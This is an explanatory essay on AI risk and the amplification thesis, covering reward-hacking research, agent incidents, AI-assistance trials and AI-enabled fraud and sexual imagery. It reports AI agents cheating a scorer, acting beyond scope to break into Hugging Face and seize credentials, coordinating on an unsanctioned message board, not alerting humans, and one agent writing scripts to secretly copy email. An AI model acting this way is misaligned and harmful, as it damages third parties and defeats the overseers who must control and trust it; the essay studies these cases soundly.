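Learning to cheat in one setting can change how a model behaves in others, which is more worrying than the cheating itself. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey of the research, describes an experiment in which researchers trained models on examples of low-stakes cheating. The models then found new ways to cheat in new settings, and in some cases misbehaved more broadly.

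*Shallow Beliefs* (2026) reports an independent test of this effect under reinforcement learning. The researchers built a simple environment in which a model could earn rewards by cheating. They ran the training four or five times per condition, then measured misalignment with separate tests. Rewarded cheating made models more misaligned on those tests if the researchers did nothing to prevent it. Training in environments that were harder to cheat reduced the effect.

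Inoculation prompting also worked. In this method, trainers tell the model in advance that exploiting the scoring is acceptable. It is odd that this helps, since the model still cheats and earns the reward. A plausible explanation is that a model rewarded for breaking a rule learns something general about breaking rules, but if it has permission, it learns only how to exploit the scoring.

The researchers also tried to get the same protection by training models on invented documents meant to instil a suitable belief. Behavioural tests suggested that the belief had taken hold, but rewarding the models for cheating still made them more misaligned. The documents had already raised misalignment before the cheating began, mainly on a test of whether a model would disrupt monitoring. The tests of belief therefore did not predict what further training would do to the models, which is a problem for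 anyone who relies on a model's good behaviour in tests, including Thorstad, who took comfort from his conversation with GPT-4o.

None of these experiments found anything like a paperclip goal, but a looser tendency to cheat and break rules did spread. This fits Salib and Goldstein's caveat that reinforcement learning could pull a system's goals away from human ones, although cheating in tests is also a very human tendency.

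### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing its models on ExploitGym, a set of tasks in which an agent must find and exploit a software flaw. It launched tens of thousands of agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another and from the internet. Within days, hundreds of them were attacking Hugging Face, which runs a platform where developers share AI models and datasets.

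Two staff members of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI investigating the agents' behaviour. They took no payment from OpenAI, though the company could redact non-public information from their report. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that roughly 1,200 agents had set up an unsanctioned message board and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on it. About 700 of them joined the attack. About 95% of the agents involved were instances of an internal research model that OpenAI never meant to release, and the rest were instances of GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already in public use.

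The trouble began with tasks that the agents could not solve. OpenAI counted 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks that none of its models had ever solved, and 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board were among them. Most of the agents had already got the right answer by cheating, but they had read about the test online and concluded that the scorer, the program that marks the answers, would check how they had found them. So they looked for ways to fool the scorer, and some thought that Hugging Face might hold useful information about it. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check how answers were found, and OpenAI says that the effort did not improve the agents' scores.

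Wijk and colleagues used GPT-5.6 Sol to classify the written reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. It labelled the main motive as understanding or getting hold of the scorer for about 60% of them, and as finding solutions or other agents' work for about 30%. The investigators did not have time to check these labels carefully, and they could not rule out that the model, which had taken part in the attack, had misled them.

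The damage was consistent with a narrow aim. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* reports Hugging Face's statement that the only customer content the intruders reached was five datasets that appeared to be connected with ExploitGym or a related test. A Hugging Face employee quoted in Fortune (2026) said the agent "wasn't trying to break things".

However, the agents understood their instructions and often wrote that the attack was outside their task. One noted that the target was out of scope and continued anyway: "However task impossible, peers doing it." A few refused to join. In another case, an agent asked the message board whether it could email the owner of a private dataset, and a second agent vetoed this as social engineering (manipulating people to get access). Such objections rarely stopped the agents for long. The investigators found no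 agent that tried to alert a human, and only three to six in all the records they examined considered it.

Most of this was unsanctioned action, on a very large scale, towards an assigned task, but one part is harder to classify. Some agents put their own tasks at risk to get information for the others, and a few ended their runs early to do so. OpenAI lists agents adopting goals from one another as one of four patterns of misalignment behind the incident. It adds that some stopped reasoning about what would help with their own task and instead sought access and credentials for the group. These agents pursued an aim that no human had set even though it hurt their success at their assigned work, which is one sign of a lasting goal.

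A less dramatic explanation, which OpenAI believes, is that the unauthorised communication began as a spillover from training some agents to work in teams. The agents were also still working together to beat the test. Nobody has shown that an inclination to help the "collective" would persist without the message board or appear in an agent doing someone's accounts.

### Instrumental behaviour or bad management

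To defenders of the paperclip argument, the attack seems to confirm Bostrom's prediction that systems with many different goals would find resources useful. In the sample of 100 agents, 66 expressed a broader interest in obtaining shared infrastructure or credentials, although nobody had asked them to value credentials. One of the investigators, writing in a personal capacity in Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, calls the incident a major warning shot and says that it might be the last.

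Stuart Russell has described the incident as a significant loss of control. Hindustan Times' *'Significant loss of control'* sets his remark beside a United Nations scientific panel's definition of the term, which is that humans cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous system. OpenAI was in that position for several days in July, and its agents went on to gain administrator access to one of its own computing clusters. OpenAI then began shutting down the test runs, and they stopped, whereas a superintelligence in Bostrom's story would have prevented the shutdown.

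The prediction also failed in one respect. Bostrom lists self-preservation first among his convergent means, but agents volunteered for experiments they expected to end their runs. His theory can accommodate this, because survival is useful only as a means, and an agent that had already spoiled its own chances might serve its goals better by helping others. But then we have to know an agent's goals before we can predict whether it will resist being switched off, which is close to what Gallow argued.

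On the rival reading, the incident is mostly an example of a company running dangerous tests badly. OpenAI had left off the safeguards it applies to its public products so that it could measure the models' full capabilities. It was also not using its software for monitoring chains of thought during these tests. OpenAI estimates that the current version would have alerted its security staff more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face's systems.

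OpenAI also had plenty of warnings. In late May, one of its teams noticed message board activity and forbidden internet access. On 27 June, an alert led staff to an ExploitGym run whose agents were using an earlier message board. OpenAI says the staff on call advised against stopping the run because they considered it unnecessary. A week later, the agents' activity knocked out the service they were misusing. OpenAI repaired it and resumed its cyber tests on 7 July, and agents had a new message board by the next day. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that the company missed several signs and failed to act on them.

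California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026. The state's attorney general accused the company of making agents "without the safeguards and monitoring necessary" to protect users (Bonk, 2026, *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident*). The complaint says OpenAI admitted losing control of agents more than 80 times during testing, though it had made only 27 such incidents public. As IBTimes UK points out, this does not mean there were 80 successful attacks, and no court has tested the allegations.

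The published timeline shows that OpenAI was hasty, but not that it was cutting corners to stay ahead of its rivals. Competition would explain the haste, though a firm with no competitors can also ignore an alarm.

The two readings conflict less than they seem to, because they explain different things. Missing safeguards explain why the agents succeeded, but not why they tried. To explain the attempt as well, the company reading has to include training, and some evidence supports including it. When OpenAI reviewed a training run that had contributed to its research model, it found that complex cheating had become more common during the run and that the training had reinforced it. If that is right, OpenAI had been rewarding its agents for a milder form of what they later did to Hugging Face.

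### Evidence that would separate the readings

One way to decide between them is to keep the same model and change its circumstances. After the attack, OpenAI built a test of how readily a model compromises infrastructure while working on ExploitGym. It found that the rate can drop more than a hundredfold when the model runs with ChatGPT's software and standing instructions. This is the best evidence for the company reading. It also counts against a lasting goal, since new instructions should not change the behaviour of a system with such a goal this much unless it was hiding its intentions.

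But a hundredfold reduction is less comforting when there are so many agents. If 10,000 of them faced impossible tasks and one in ten would attack something, the reduction would still leave ten of the 1,000 attackers. In July a single agent found the Hugging Face credentials and shared them with all the others. OpenAI itself concludes that current models are capable enough to make incidents of lost control possible.

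The history of a model's training would also help decide between these readings. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* lists what METR wants such inquiries to establish, including whether particular training runs reinforced the misbehaviour and whether the agents would have been willing to do worse. The August investigation covered neither point. If a developer removed the rewarded cheating and the impossible tasks from training, and the new model no longer attacked anything, the company reading would explain the attempt as well as its success. If the new model still broke into other people's systems whenever that would help with its task, that would be strong evidence for the instrumental reading.

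A similar but rougher test is whether incidents become rarer as developers fix bad configuration, as they should if that was the whole problem. California alleges that on 20 September, after OpenAI had tightened its security, another agent escaped during training and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI reportedly detected this within minutes, but the run continued for two more hours until human reviewers intervened. This suggests the repairs were incomplete, which fits both readings. Incident counts are also hard to interpret without the number of runs, and better monitoring will raise them at first.

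The most informative cases for judging whether a system has a lasting goal would be those where its behaviour served no assigned task, and there are a few odd candidates. *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue* (Forlini, 2026) mentions one that involved removing an "obligation to be subservient". Hindustan Times describes another, which OpenAI disclosed on 18 November. An agent whose working context had just been reset wrote scripts that would have secretly copied outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient, but it never ran them. OpenAI suspects that the behaviour was a side effect of training models to resist prompt injections, which are instructions hidden in the material a model reads.

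The agent had nothing obvious to gain from the emails, so the case fits neither reading well. One script that never ran is weak evidence of a goal. The evidence would be much stronger if other agents, working on unrelated tasks, kept writing scripts that emailed the same kind of recipient.

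## The claim that technology amplifies existing human aims

The amplification thesis does not depend on machines having aims of their own. It predates today's AI, and much of the original evidence for it comes from newspapers, school computers and village internet kiosks.

### Newspapers, politics and school computers

The thesis draws partly on the knowledge gap hypothesis, which Tichenor, Donohue and Olien (1970) proposed in *Mass Media Flow and Differential Growth in Knowledge*. It holds that when the media give a subject more coverage, people of higher social status learn about it faster than people of lower status, so the gap in knowledge grows. Part of the evidence came from polls that asked Americans whether they expected people to reach the moon. Between 1949 and 1965, the share who expected it rose from under 20% to over 80% among the college-educated, but reached only 38% among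 those with a grade-school education.

Tichenor and colleagues gave several reasons for the gap. Educated people read more easily, know more of the background and talk to more people who follow the news. They also seek out such news, and newspapers wrote with them in mind. A newspaper strike in 1959 provided a rough test. After a week without papers, college-educated people in the affected community answered an average of 0.44 more questions about current events, out of 11, than people with a high-school education. In a nearby community that still had its paper, the difference was 1.08. But the two communities differed in other ways, and nobody had tested their residents before the strike.

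Later research mostly supports the hypothesis. Lind and Boomgaarden (2019), in *What we do and don't know*, pooled studies published between 1966 and 2018 and found that more media information widens the gap between more and less educated people. Online media appear to widen it, while television only maintains it.

Philip Agre, who taught information studies at the University of California, Los Angeles, applied the idea of amplification to politics. In *Real-Time Politics* (Agre, 2002), he objected to asking what effect the internet has on democracy, as if it had the same effect everywhere. People in a party or a pressure group already have goals and ways of pursuing them, and they adopt a new technology where it helps. He wrote, "The Internet changes nothing on its own, but it can amplify existing forces", and added that the amplified forces might change something.

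That addition separates Agre's view from what he calls the reinforcement model, which predicts that new technology will leave the structure of power as it was. He expected amplified forces to conflict. Cheaper opinion research, for example, helps candidates find the voters in the middle, which makes elections closer. It also helps party strategists draw district boundaries that make seats safe, and in the American Congress this second effect had far outweighed the first. He also allowed that some institutions might collapse under the strain, so amplification could lead to a new structure.

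Mark Warschauer, an education researcher, found a similar pattern in schools. *Technology and equity in schooling* (Warschauer, Knobel and Stone, 2004) compared eight California high schools in richer and poorer areas. The schools had similar numbers of students per computer, but the poorer ones had less reliable support. One teacher spent a year in a classroom with an internet connection but no computer, then moved to one with a computer but no connection.

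Homework widened the gap even though the teachers meant well. In the poorer schools, 84% of the students surveyed had a computer at home, but teachers assumed only about half did and avoided setting homework that needed one. In the richer schools, 99% had one, and teachers set such homework freely and saved class time for more important material. Warschauer and his colleagues concluded that the technology served to "amplify existing forms of inequality". According to UCI News' *Rethinking the Digital Divide*, he also says that a dysfunctional school with new computers is still a dysfunctional school. The comparison did not measure how unequal the schools would have been without computers, so it is better evidence that they benefited unequally than that computers made them more unequal.

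### Access, capacity and motivation

Kentaro Toyama came to the thesis through his work at a Microsoft research laboratory that he helped to start in India. Hindi recounts that Toyama oversaw or took part in more than 50 projects there that were meant to help poorer communities through digital technology. Most succeeded as research but had no effect on anyone's life. He concluded that the real obstacles were people's lack of education, corrupt or dysfunctional organisations, and leaders who didn't care.

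Toyama's *Technology as Amplifier in International Development* (2011) combines the work of Tichenor, Agre and Warschauer into a general theory that technology multiplies people's capacity to do what they intend. It describes three mechanisms by which this widens the gap between rich and poor.

**Differential access.** Technology costs money to buy, run and replace, and companies design it for customers who can pay. Toyama notes that Africa has an estimated 2,000 or more languages, yet almost all the software people used there was in European languages.

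**Differential capacity.** Toyama asks the reader to imagine an academic researcher and a very poor farmer from a remote village. Each has 24 hours to raise as much money as possible for charity, using only an internet-connected computer. The researcher would raise far more, thanks to a better education, richer acquaintances and more self-confidence. The computers are identical, so the difference must come from the people.

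People also want different things from technology, which Toyama calls differential motivation. When a village got a computer, the main users were young men who played games and watched films or pornography. Toyama doesn't criticise them, noting that well-paid office workers don't spend their evenings taking career advice from their phones either. He adds that a farmer whose harvest has always depended on pests and weather may have learned that effort changes little.

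The fundraising story shows that equal tools don't produce equal results, but not that the computer widened the gap. The researcher would also raise more money without one, by collecting donations around the office. To show amplification, we would have to compare the gap with and without the computer.

Toyama's field evidence comes closer to doing this. Telecentres were internet kiosks that governments, charities and companies set up in poor villages. One in southern India let a farmer consult an agricultural expert by video, which saved his okra crop and more than a hundred dollars. But many kiosks closed within months or years because they could not cover their costs. Kiosks often stood in the upper-caste part of a village, which kept lower-caste people away. The best single predictor of a kiosk's success was a capable person devoted to it. Public libraries in the United States did better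 with similar equipment, which Toyama attributes to stronger institutions and a better-educated public.

### A toy model

A small calculation, which is an illustration and not Toyama's own, shows what the word "amplify" commits him to:

outcome = tool × capacity × intent

Suppose two schools have capacities of 8 and 2. Both want their pupils to learn, so each has an intent of 1, and each starts with a tool value of 1. The table compares three kinds of new tool.

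| | Stronger school | Weaker school | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| No new tool | 8 | 2 | 6 |
| Tool multiplies by 1.5 | 12 | 3 | 9 |
| Tool adds 4 to each | 12 | 6 | 6 |
| Tool guarantees a minimum of 6 | 8 | 6 | 2 |

Only the tool that multiplies is an amplifier in Toyama's sense. It widens the gap from 6 to 9, but the stronger school's result is still four times the weaker one's. Toyama goes further and writes that technology makes the rich "proportionately richer". If he means that the ratio also grows, the stronger school must get a better multiplier, perhaps because it can pay for the full version of the software. If this unequal access gives the schools multipliers of 1.5 and 1.1, their results are 12 and 2.2, and the ratio rises from 4 to about 5.5.

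Hostile intent makes the result negative. A skilled fraudster with a capacity of 8 and an intent of −1 does 8 units of harm without the tool and 12 with the multiplier. For a clumsy fraudster with a capacity of 2, the multiplier raises the harm only from 2 to 3, while the guaranteed minimum raises it from 2 to 6. The kind of tool that helps the weaker school most would therefore also be the most useful to incompetent criminals. Researchers who study misuse use the term "uplift" for the extra ability that AI gives a person compared with the tools they would otherwise use.

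An AI system with aims of its own does not fit into the product. Its effect has to be a separate term:

outcome = (tool × capacity × intent) + effect of the system's own aims

If every user became kind and honest overnight, the effects that come from users' aims would improve, but the effects the technology itself adds would not change. The paperclip account differs from the amplification thesis here because it describes a machine whose added effects are larger than everything else.

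### Where the remedy lies

Toyama concludes from this that the remedy lies in law, culture and social norms. In an example from the 2023 notice by the University of Michigan School of Information, ChatGPT helps honest writers brainstorm and bad students cheat, so he would address the cheating. He later told Hindi that, whatever happens with AI, each individual has to try to become a better person. He also bans laptops and phones from some of his classes.

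If harm is human intent multiplied by the power of a tool, then making the tool less powerful reduces the harm even when the intent stays the same. A voice-cloning service that required proof of consent, for example, would be less useful to fraudsters. A law can require such a check as easily as it can punish the fraud. In a 2011 paper, Toyama discusses the slogan that people, not guns, kill people, and accepts both that violence requires intent and that guns magnify that intent. Supporters and opponents of gun control can therefore both accept the amplification thesis. The thesis gives good reason to doubt that better technology will make bad institutions good, but it leaves open whether to restrict dangerous technology.

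A reply to Toyama in Boston Review argues that if companies can design technology to suit the rich, others can design it to suit the poor, which it proposes to do through "affirmative-action engineering". Its main example is Ushahidi, a platform first used to map election violence in Kenya from reports by the public. Toyama's mechanisms don't rule out such tools, but his kiosks were also meant to serve the poor, and most of them disappointed.

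### Who gains from AI assistance

Randomised trials can make the comparison that the fundraising story lacks. They give an AI assistant to some people but not others, then measure the gap between strong and weak performers in each group. The best-known early studies of AI at work found evidence against amplification, and *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues, 2026) summarises several of them. Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond studied the introduction of an assistant among 5,172 customer-support agents. Problems solved per hour rose by 15% on average and by roughly 30% to 34% among novice or lower-skilled agents, but the most experienced agents gained little. In Noy and Zhang's online experiment with 444 college-educated professionals, access to ChatGPT improved output by about 0.45 standard deviations (a measure of how widely scores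 are spread), and weaker performers gained more.

In a trial with a very different result, Otis and colleagues gave Kenyan entrepreneurs an AI business adviser and found no significant average effect on revenue and profits. Entrepreneurs who had been doing well did better, while those who had been doing badly did worse. The weaker businesses fared worse than they would in the toy model, where a tool that multiplies by more than 1 still helps them a little.

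In *Verified, not generated*, Dang and Nguyen (2026) offer an explanation for both patterns. They argue that before people can benefit from AI output, someone has to separate the usable parts from the rest, and they call the expertise this takes the "judgement burden". The support agents' assistant had learned from the conversations of successful colleagues, so its suggestions were mostly safe to follow. The Kenyan entrepreneurs asked similar questions and received similar advice, but had to decide for themselves which of it to act on. If this is right, AI should help weaker users most when someone competent has checked its output first.

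Dang and Nguyen studied AI-generated podcasts, question lists and study guides in a first-year economics course at a British university. Students received these materials for one half of the course, after a named tutor had checked them. They received nothing comparable for the other half, and the previous year's students had none for either half. The comparison covered 170 students across the two year groups. Access to the materials was associated with a gain of 2.34 marks out of 50, and about three-quarters of that gain came from the bottom fifth of the mark distribution.

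The gain matched the theory's prediction, but this was not a randomised trial. Students may have moved revision time from the half without the new materials to the half with them. More importantly, no group received unchecked materials. Dang and Nguyen acknowledge that extra study guides of any kind might have helped the weakest students most. The judgement burden is therefore still a plausible explanation, but nobody has isolated its effect.

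Cruces and colleagues ran a randomised trial in Argentina in late 2025 with 1,174 adults aged 25 to 45. Each participant received an email from an imaginary boss, studied several sources of information, and wrote a reply that diagnosed a business problem and proposed a solution. Without AI, more educated participants outperformed less educated ones by 0.548 standard deviations. An assistant based on OpenAI's GPT-4.1 cut the gap by about three-quarters, to 0.139. Both groups improved, the less educated by 1.242 standard deviations and the more educated by 0.834.

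Multiplying everyone's performance would have widened this gap, and adding the same amount to everyone's would have left it unchanged. The result falls somewhere between an equal addition and a guaranteed minimum. The task took about 20 minutes and required no specialist knowledge, so the result is weak evidence about careers, but for a task of this kind it is the clearest evidence against the claim that technology must favour people who are already capable.

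Other recent results are more mixed. Cruces and colleagues cite work by Daniotti and colleagues on more than 160,000 software developers, in which the gains went mainly to experienced developers. *Generative AI and the Productivity Divide* (2026) reports that access to a language model narrowed the differences in learning that normally follow from grades and prior knowledge, but opened a new gap between people who were good at working with AI and people who were not. Novices had the most room to improve, but those who used the AI badly improved much less. AI may therefore amplify a different ability from the one schools measure.

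### Borrowed capacity

The Argentine trial conflicts with Toyama's statement that technology cannot substitute for missing capacity. His defenders can reply that the assistant supplied that capacity only while people were using it. After the main task, participants answered further questions about the problem without AI. The less educated people who had used the assistant did slightly better than those who had not, by 0.171 standard deviations, but they still scored 0.200 below the more educated users. Those who had relied heavily on the AI did much better on these questions only if they had also worked hard at the task themselves.

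Lending people an ability can even harm them. Dang and Nguyen describe an experiment by Bastani and colleagues in which high-school students with unrestricted access to GPT-4 did better in mathematics practice but worse in the exam, when they no longer had access. A version with safeguards for learning largely avoided this harm.

However, an ability that depends on a tool is nearly as useful as one's own if access to the tool is secure. People who carry a calculator everywhere seldom suffer for being bad at long division. Whether people can rely on AI in the same way depends on who can get it, on what terms, and how much of it.

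Sharp, Bilgin and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Inequality*, examine this for AI agents, distinguishing between their availability, quality and quantity. Suppose a tenant uses one cheap agent to contest a rent increase, and the landlord has a thousand excellent ones. Both can do more than before, but the gap between them may have grown. Sharp and colleagues think people with few alternatives are likely to depend most on their agents and so be most exposed when the service fails. They also doubt that the narrowing of gaps found among workers with AI tools would last once agents run whole processes with little human input. But they take seriously the possibility that agents could reduce inequality, since cheap, widely available ones could fill in forms, claim benefits and negotiate for people who now get none of that help.

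Toyama's claim about capacity therefore needs amending. AI can supply much of that capacity, at least for short tasks, and as it does, unequal access becomes the more important of his mechanisms. The trials barely test his claim about intent, because the Argentine participants earned more for better answers and so had every reason to want what the experimenters wanted. Testing that claim would require giving the assistant to people who meant to do harm.

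### Catalogues, markets and feedback

The view that large AI models are not really agents supports the amplification thesis. *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues, 2025) compares them with writing and print, which give people access to what others have recorded, and with markets and bureaucracies, which reorganise information so that large numbers of people can coordinate. A language model condenses an enormous body of text into something a person can question, much as a market price condenses many facts about production into one number. Someone who asks a chatbot for help with a job application is dealing indirectly with thousands of earlier applicants, and with the workers whose ratings trained the model.

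On this view, the machine's apparent intelligence is really human intelligence, which is consistent with Toyama's claim. But markets and bureaucracies also produce results that nobody intended. Farrell and colleagues give the example of central banks that reduced the financial economy to a few key variables and paid little attention to housing, where instability built up until the crisis of 2008. They have a similar worry that AI could make culture more uniform. Models tend to be most accurate about what is common in their training data and least accurate about what is rare, so heavy use could make writing and thought more alike. This could happen without any user wanting it or any machine pursuing it. The toy model also omits this harm, because it calculates one user's outcome at a time, and the harm appears only when many harmless outcomes are combined.

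The model also treats intent as fixed, although tools can change what people want. The reply in Boston Review points out that users often discover what a technology is good for only after they have it. The people who brought kiosks to Indian villages, for example, did not expect them to be used for games and pornography.

A bias can pass from people to an AI program and back again. Suppose a manager favours graduates of one university by 5 points out of 100, and a company trains a screening program on her decisions. The program exaggerates the bias by a fifth. She gets used to its shortlists, her judgement shifts to match, and the company trains the next version on her new decisions. After four rounds, the bias has passed 10 points, though she never decided to be more prejudiced. These figures are invented, and a real bias might just as well fade, for instance if rejected applicants complained.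 But where the bias does grow in this way, it is misleading to say that the program only amplified an existing aim, because the program has also helped to form that aim.

### Delegates

Farrell and colleagues allow that an artificial system could in principle revise its own picture of the world and form new goals. In March 2025 they judged all existing systems to be very far from this, and they likened language models to library card catalogues. That comparison became harder to defend sixteen months later, when OpenAI's agents organised the attack on Hugging Face. Farrell and colleagues may still be right that such abilities come largely from human writing, but that does not settle whether a system acts as an agent.

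Sharp and colleagues describe agents as delegates rather than tools, because the user hands over a goal and the agent works out the steps. Delegates can still amplify human intent, and people have always used them. A factory owner who hires a manager gets far more done without approving each decision, and the owner's intentions still matter. Much of what Sharp and colleagues fear is amplification of this familiar kind, such as rich people using better agents to get more out of hospitals and courts.

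The amplification thesis has difficulty with the means an agent chooses, as with the assistant that breaks into a restaurant's booking system to get its user a table. The user's intent explains the break-in if she would have approved of it, since the agent then merely made it easier. If she would have been horrified, her intent explains only why the agent was dealing with the restaurant, and the break-in belongs in the added term, even if the agent has no lasting goal and will never break into anything again. The thesis can therefore account for delegation as long as users would endorse what their agents do, but it explains less as agents choose more of the steps themselves.

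### Whether any result could count against it

Critics can also complain that the thesis can explain any outcome. If AI narrows a gap, a supporter can say that it amplified the good intentions of whoever provided it. If AI widens the gap, the supporter can say that it amplified unequal abilities, and if nothing changes, that there was nothing to amplify. Agre comes close to conceding this when he writes that the internet amplifies so many conflicting forces that nobody has enough information to add them up. He recommends studying each case separately, which is sensible advice for a historian but doesn't much help someone who has to decide now whether a hospital should buy an AI system.

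Toyama's bolder version implies that a tool given equally to everyone will leave weaker users further behind. The Argentine trial found otherwise, which suggests the theory is partly wrong but also shows that it can be tested. It would become untestable if its defenders explained every such result by proposing a new kind of capacity afterwards, such as skill at using AI. Dang and Nguyen avoided this by stating that gains concentrated among average or strong students would have counted against their theory, even if the average gain had been the same.

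Claims about the harm from AI could meet the same standard. In Toyama's example of face recognition, someone could rank police departments by their rate of wrongful arrests before their cities buy the software. If the thesis is right, wrongful arrests will then rise mainly in the departments with the worst records. If they rise just as much in the departments with the best records, the fault is probably in the software, and better police officers will not be enough to fix the problem.

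## Existing harms that AI has enlarged, with the evidence

Anyone who claims that AI has amplified a harm is comparing the actual world with one without AI. To support the claim, they need to know what people did before AI, what AI changed, how large the measured change is, and how much of it would have happened anyway. The first two are fairly easy to establish for five familiar harms.

| Harm | Before AI | What AI changes |
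|---|---|---|
| Fraud and impersonation | Callers with a script, forged letters, rooms full of people typing messages | Cheap conversations in any quantity, and convincing copies of voices and faces |
| Sexual images made without consent | Photo editing, then specialised websites and apps | Almost no skill needed, and sometimes instant publication |
| Discrimination | Biased recruiters, lenders, police officers and doctors | One set of biases applied to very many people |
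| Hacking | Skilled people with automated tools | Less skill and labour needed for each attack |
| Political persuasion and surveillance | Canvassers, advertisements, informers | Individual attention to far more people |

The other two are much harder. Police forces and banks count crimes, but nobody can count how many the same people would have committed with older tools.

### Fraud and impersonation

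In 2025, the Internet Crime Complaint Center, which collects reports of online crime for the FBI, began labelling complaints related to AI. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) lists 22,364 complaints with this label, about 2% of the roughly one million total. Reported losses from these complaints were $893 million, about 4% of the $20.9 billion for all complaints.

The label means only that a complaint refers to AI. A complaint gets the label even if the victim wrongly guesses that a chatbot was involved, but not if the victim confided in a chatbot for months without suspecting it. The FBI believes that many victims don't realise AI was used against them. It points out that investment fraud cost over $8 billion, but victims connected only $632 million of that with AI. The gap would look the same, however, if most fraudsters weren't using AI.

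The average AI-related complaint involved a loss of about $40,000, nearly twice the average for all complaints. Most of the difference arises because investment fraud, which is very expensive for its victims, makes up a larger share of the AI-related complaints, so the gap doesn't show that AI makes fraudsters twice as effective. Among investment complaints alone, the average loss was about $145,000 where the victim mentioned AI and $118,500 overall. Cloned voices account for little of the money. Victims reported losing over $5 million to "distress" scams like the call Deborah Del Mastro received.

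Even a perfect count of the frauds that involved AI would not tell us how much fraud AI caused. AI's share of a harm is

(harm that occurred − harm that would have occurred without AI) / harm that occurred

A fraudster who clones a voice might have taken the same money by imitating it well over a bad telephone line. In that case, AI was used in the crime but did not increase the loss. Including such cases makes the FBI's count too high as a measure of the harm AI has added, though the count also misses cases where victims don't notice that AI was used.

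The FBI's data are compatible with AI having caused about $360 million of the losses reported in 2025, or about $4.5 billion. The lower figure is right if victims notice half of the AI used against them and would have lost 80% of the money anyway. The higher figure, which is more than the entire rise in reported losses since 2024, is right if they notice only a tenth of it and would have lost half the money anyway.

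Allowing for crimes that victims never report raises the estimated losses from online crime but leaves AI's share at about 4%. beSpacific's *Americans Lost an Estimated $148 Billion to Online Scams & Crimes* (2026) cites a Consumer Federation of America estimate that makes this allowance and puts losses at $148.2 billion, including $6.3 billion from AI-enabled fraud. Both figures are about seven times the FBI's.

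AI's effect on fraud depends partly on whose labour it replaces. The FBI attributes cryptocurrency investment scams, which cost Americans $7.2 billion in 2025, largely to gangs in Southeast Asia that force trafficked people to run them. Chatbots can produce thousands of different conversations quickly, but these gangs already had many people typing messages. If they replaced their captives with software, the scam victims might lose the same amount, but the harm to the captives would change greatly.

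British losses to authorised push payment fraud, in which a criminal tricks people into sending the money themselves, were slightly lower in 2025 than in 2021, the year before ChatGPT appeared. Fluent chatbots ought to make this sort of crime easier. City AM's *Fraud losses surge as scammers use AI to manipulate victims* puts the losses at £583.2 million in 2021 and £576.4 million in 2025, after a 19% rise that year. It takes the fact that two-thirds of cases began online to reflect the use of AI, but plenty of scams began online before chatbots existed.

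AI may still have made a difference, because the annual total depends on what both criminals and banks did, and banks were improving too. Which?'s *Fraud losses hit £1.17bn for second year running* reports that the number of push payment cases fell by 20% in 2024, which the banks' trade body attributed to better detection and more careful customers. Without AI, losses might have kept falling.

The number of cases can also overstate the number of victims. Payment Expert (2026) reports a record 4.06 million confirmed cases for 2025, up 11%, and describes this as eight people defrauded every minute. But UK Finance (2026), the trade body that publishes the figures, counts each card or account as a case, so the theft of a purse with three cards in it could produce three cases. Losses to unauthorised fraud, most of it on cards, fell by 5% in the same year.

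Banks and payment firms told Open Banking (2026), the body behind a British system for paying directly from bank accounts, that fraud on the system was becoming more sophisticated without changing fundamentally, and was growing roughly in line with payments. This evidence is anecdotal, but it fits the British figures better than talk of an AI crime wave does. AI has very probably made some frauds cheaper to commit, but any estimate of how much extra money people have lost as a result is still a guess.

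### Sexual images made without consent

The clearest evidence of a sudden change comes from Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI. Grok answers requests publicly on the social network X, and from late December 2025 users asked it to undress women and children in real photographs. Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) found in *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* that it posted more than 4.4 million images in the nine days from 31 December, when Musk shared a picture of himself in a bikini, up from 311,762 in the previous nine days.

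This fourteenfold rise covers images of every kind. To find the sexual ones, Conger and colleagues ran two AI models on 525,000 of the images. One looked for women, the other judged whether the image was sexual, and people then checked a selection. They concluded that at least 41% of the images, or 1.8 million, were sexualised images of women. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a British non-profit, examined a random sample of 20,000 and arrived at about three million, but it also counted men and children, and its definition of a sexual image included people in swimwear. The sample contained 101 sexualised images of children, from which the centre estimated a total of more than 23,000. (With so few in the sample, chance alone would allow anything from about 19,000 to 28,000.)

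These estimates are weaker evidence about consent than the headlines suggested. According to Particle.news' *Report Says Grok Flooded X With 3 Million Sexualized Images*, the centre cautioned that it had not looked at the original photographs or the requests, and had not determined who consented. The OECD's *Grok AI Generated Millions of Non-Consensual Sexualized Images, Including Minors* (2026), an entry in its database of AI incidents, nevertheless calls all three million images non-consensual in an AI-written description.

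The AI detection company Copyleaks gave a far lower "conservative" estimate of about one nonconsensual sexualised image a minute in the posts it observed on 31 December, Indicator reports. The centre's total works out at 190 a minute, according to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*. Both figures can be right, because Copyleaks looked at the start of the surge and counted only images it judged nonconsensual. Neither figure is the number of victims, since one woman may appear in hundreds of images.

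Much of the intent existed before Grok. Fedorczyk (2026), in *Chatbot-driven sexual abuse?*, places the episode within a wider culture of online misogyny. Mr. Deepfakes, one of the largest forums for faked sexual material, hosted 43,000 videos of 3,800 people at its peak in 2023. In *Sexualized images on X*, written for the research group AlgorithmWatch, Marsh points out that the problem on X also extends well beyond Grok. Marsh quotes a post that invites readers to see a neighbour without clothes, and reports that X blocked the group's research on such material.

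The nine-day comparison is still better evidence of amplification than anything in the fraud statistics, because so little else changed. X had much the same users in both periods, and their attitudes to women can't have altered much over New Year. But everyone could now see how easy it was to act on those attitudes by typing a sentence. When X restricted the feature to paying users on 8 January, the number of images dropped significantly.

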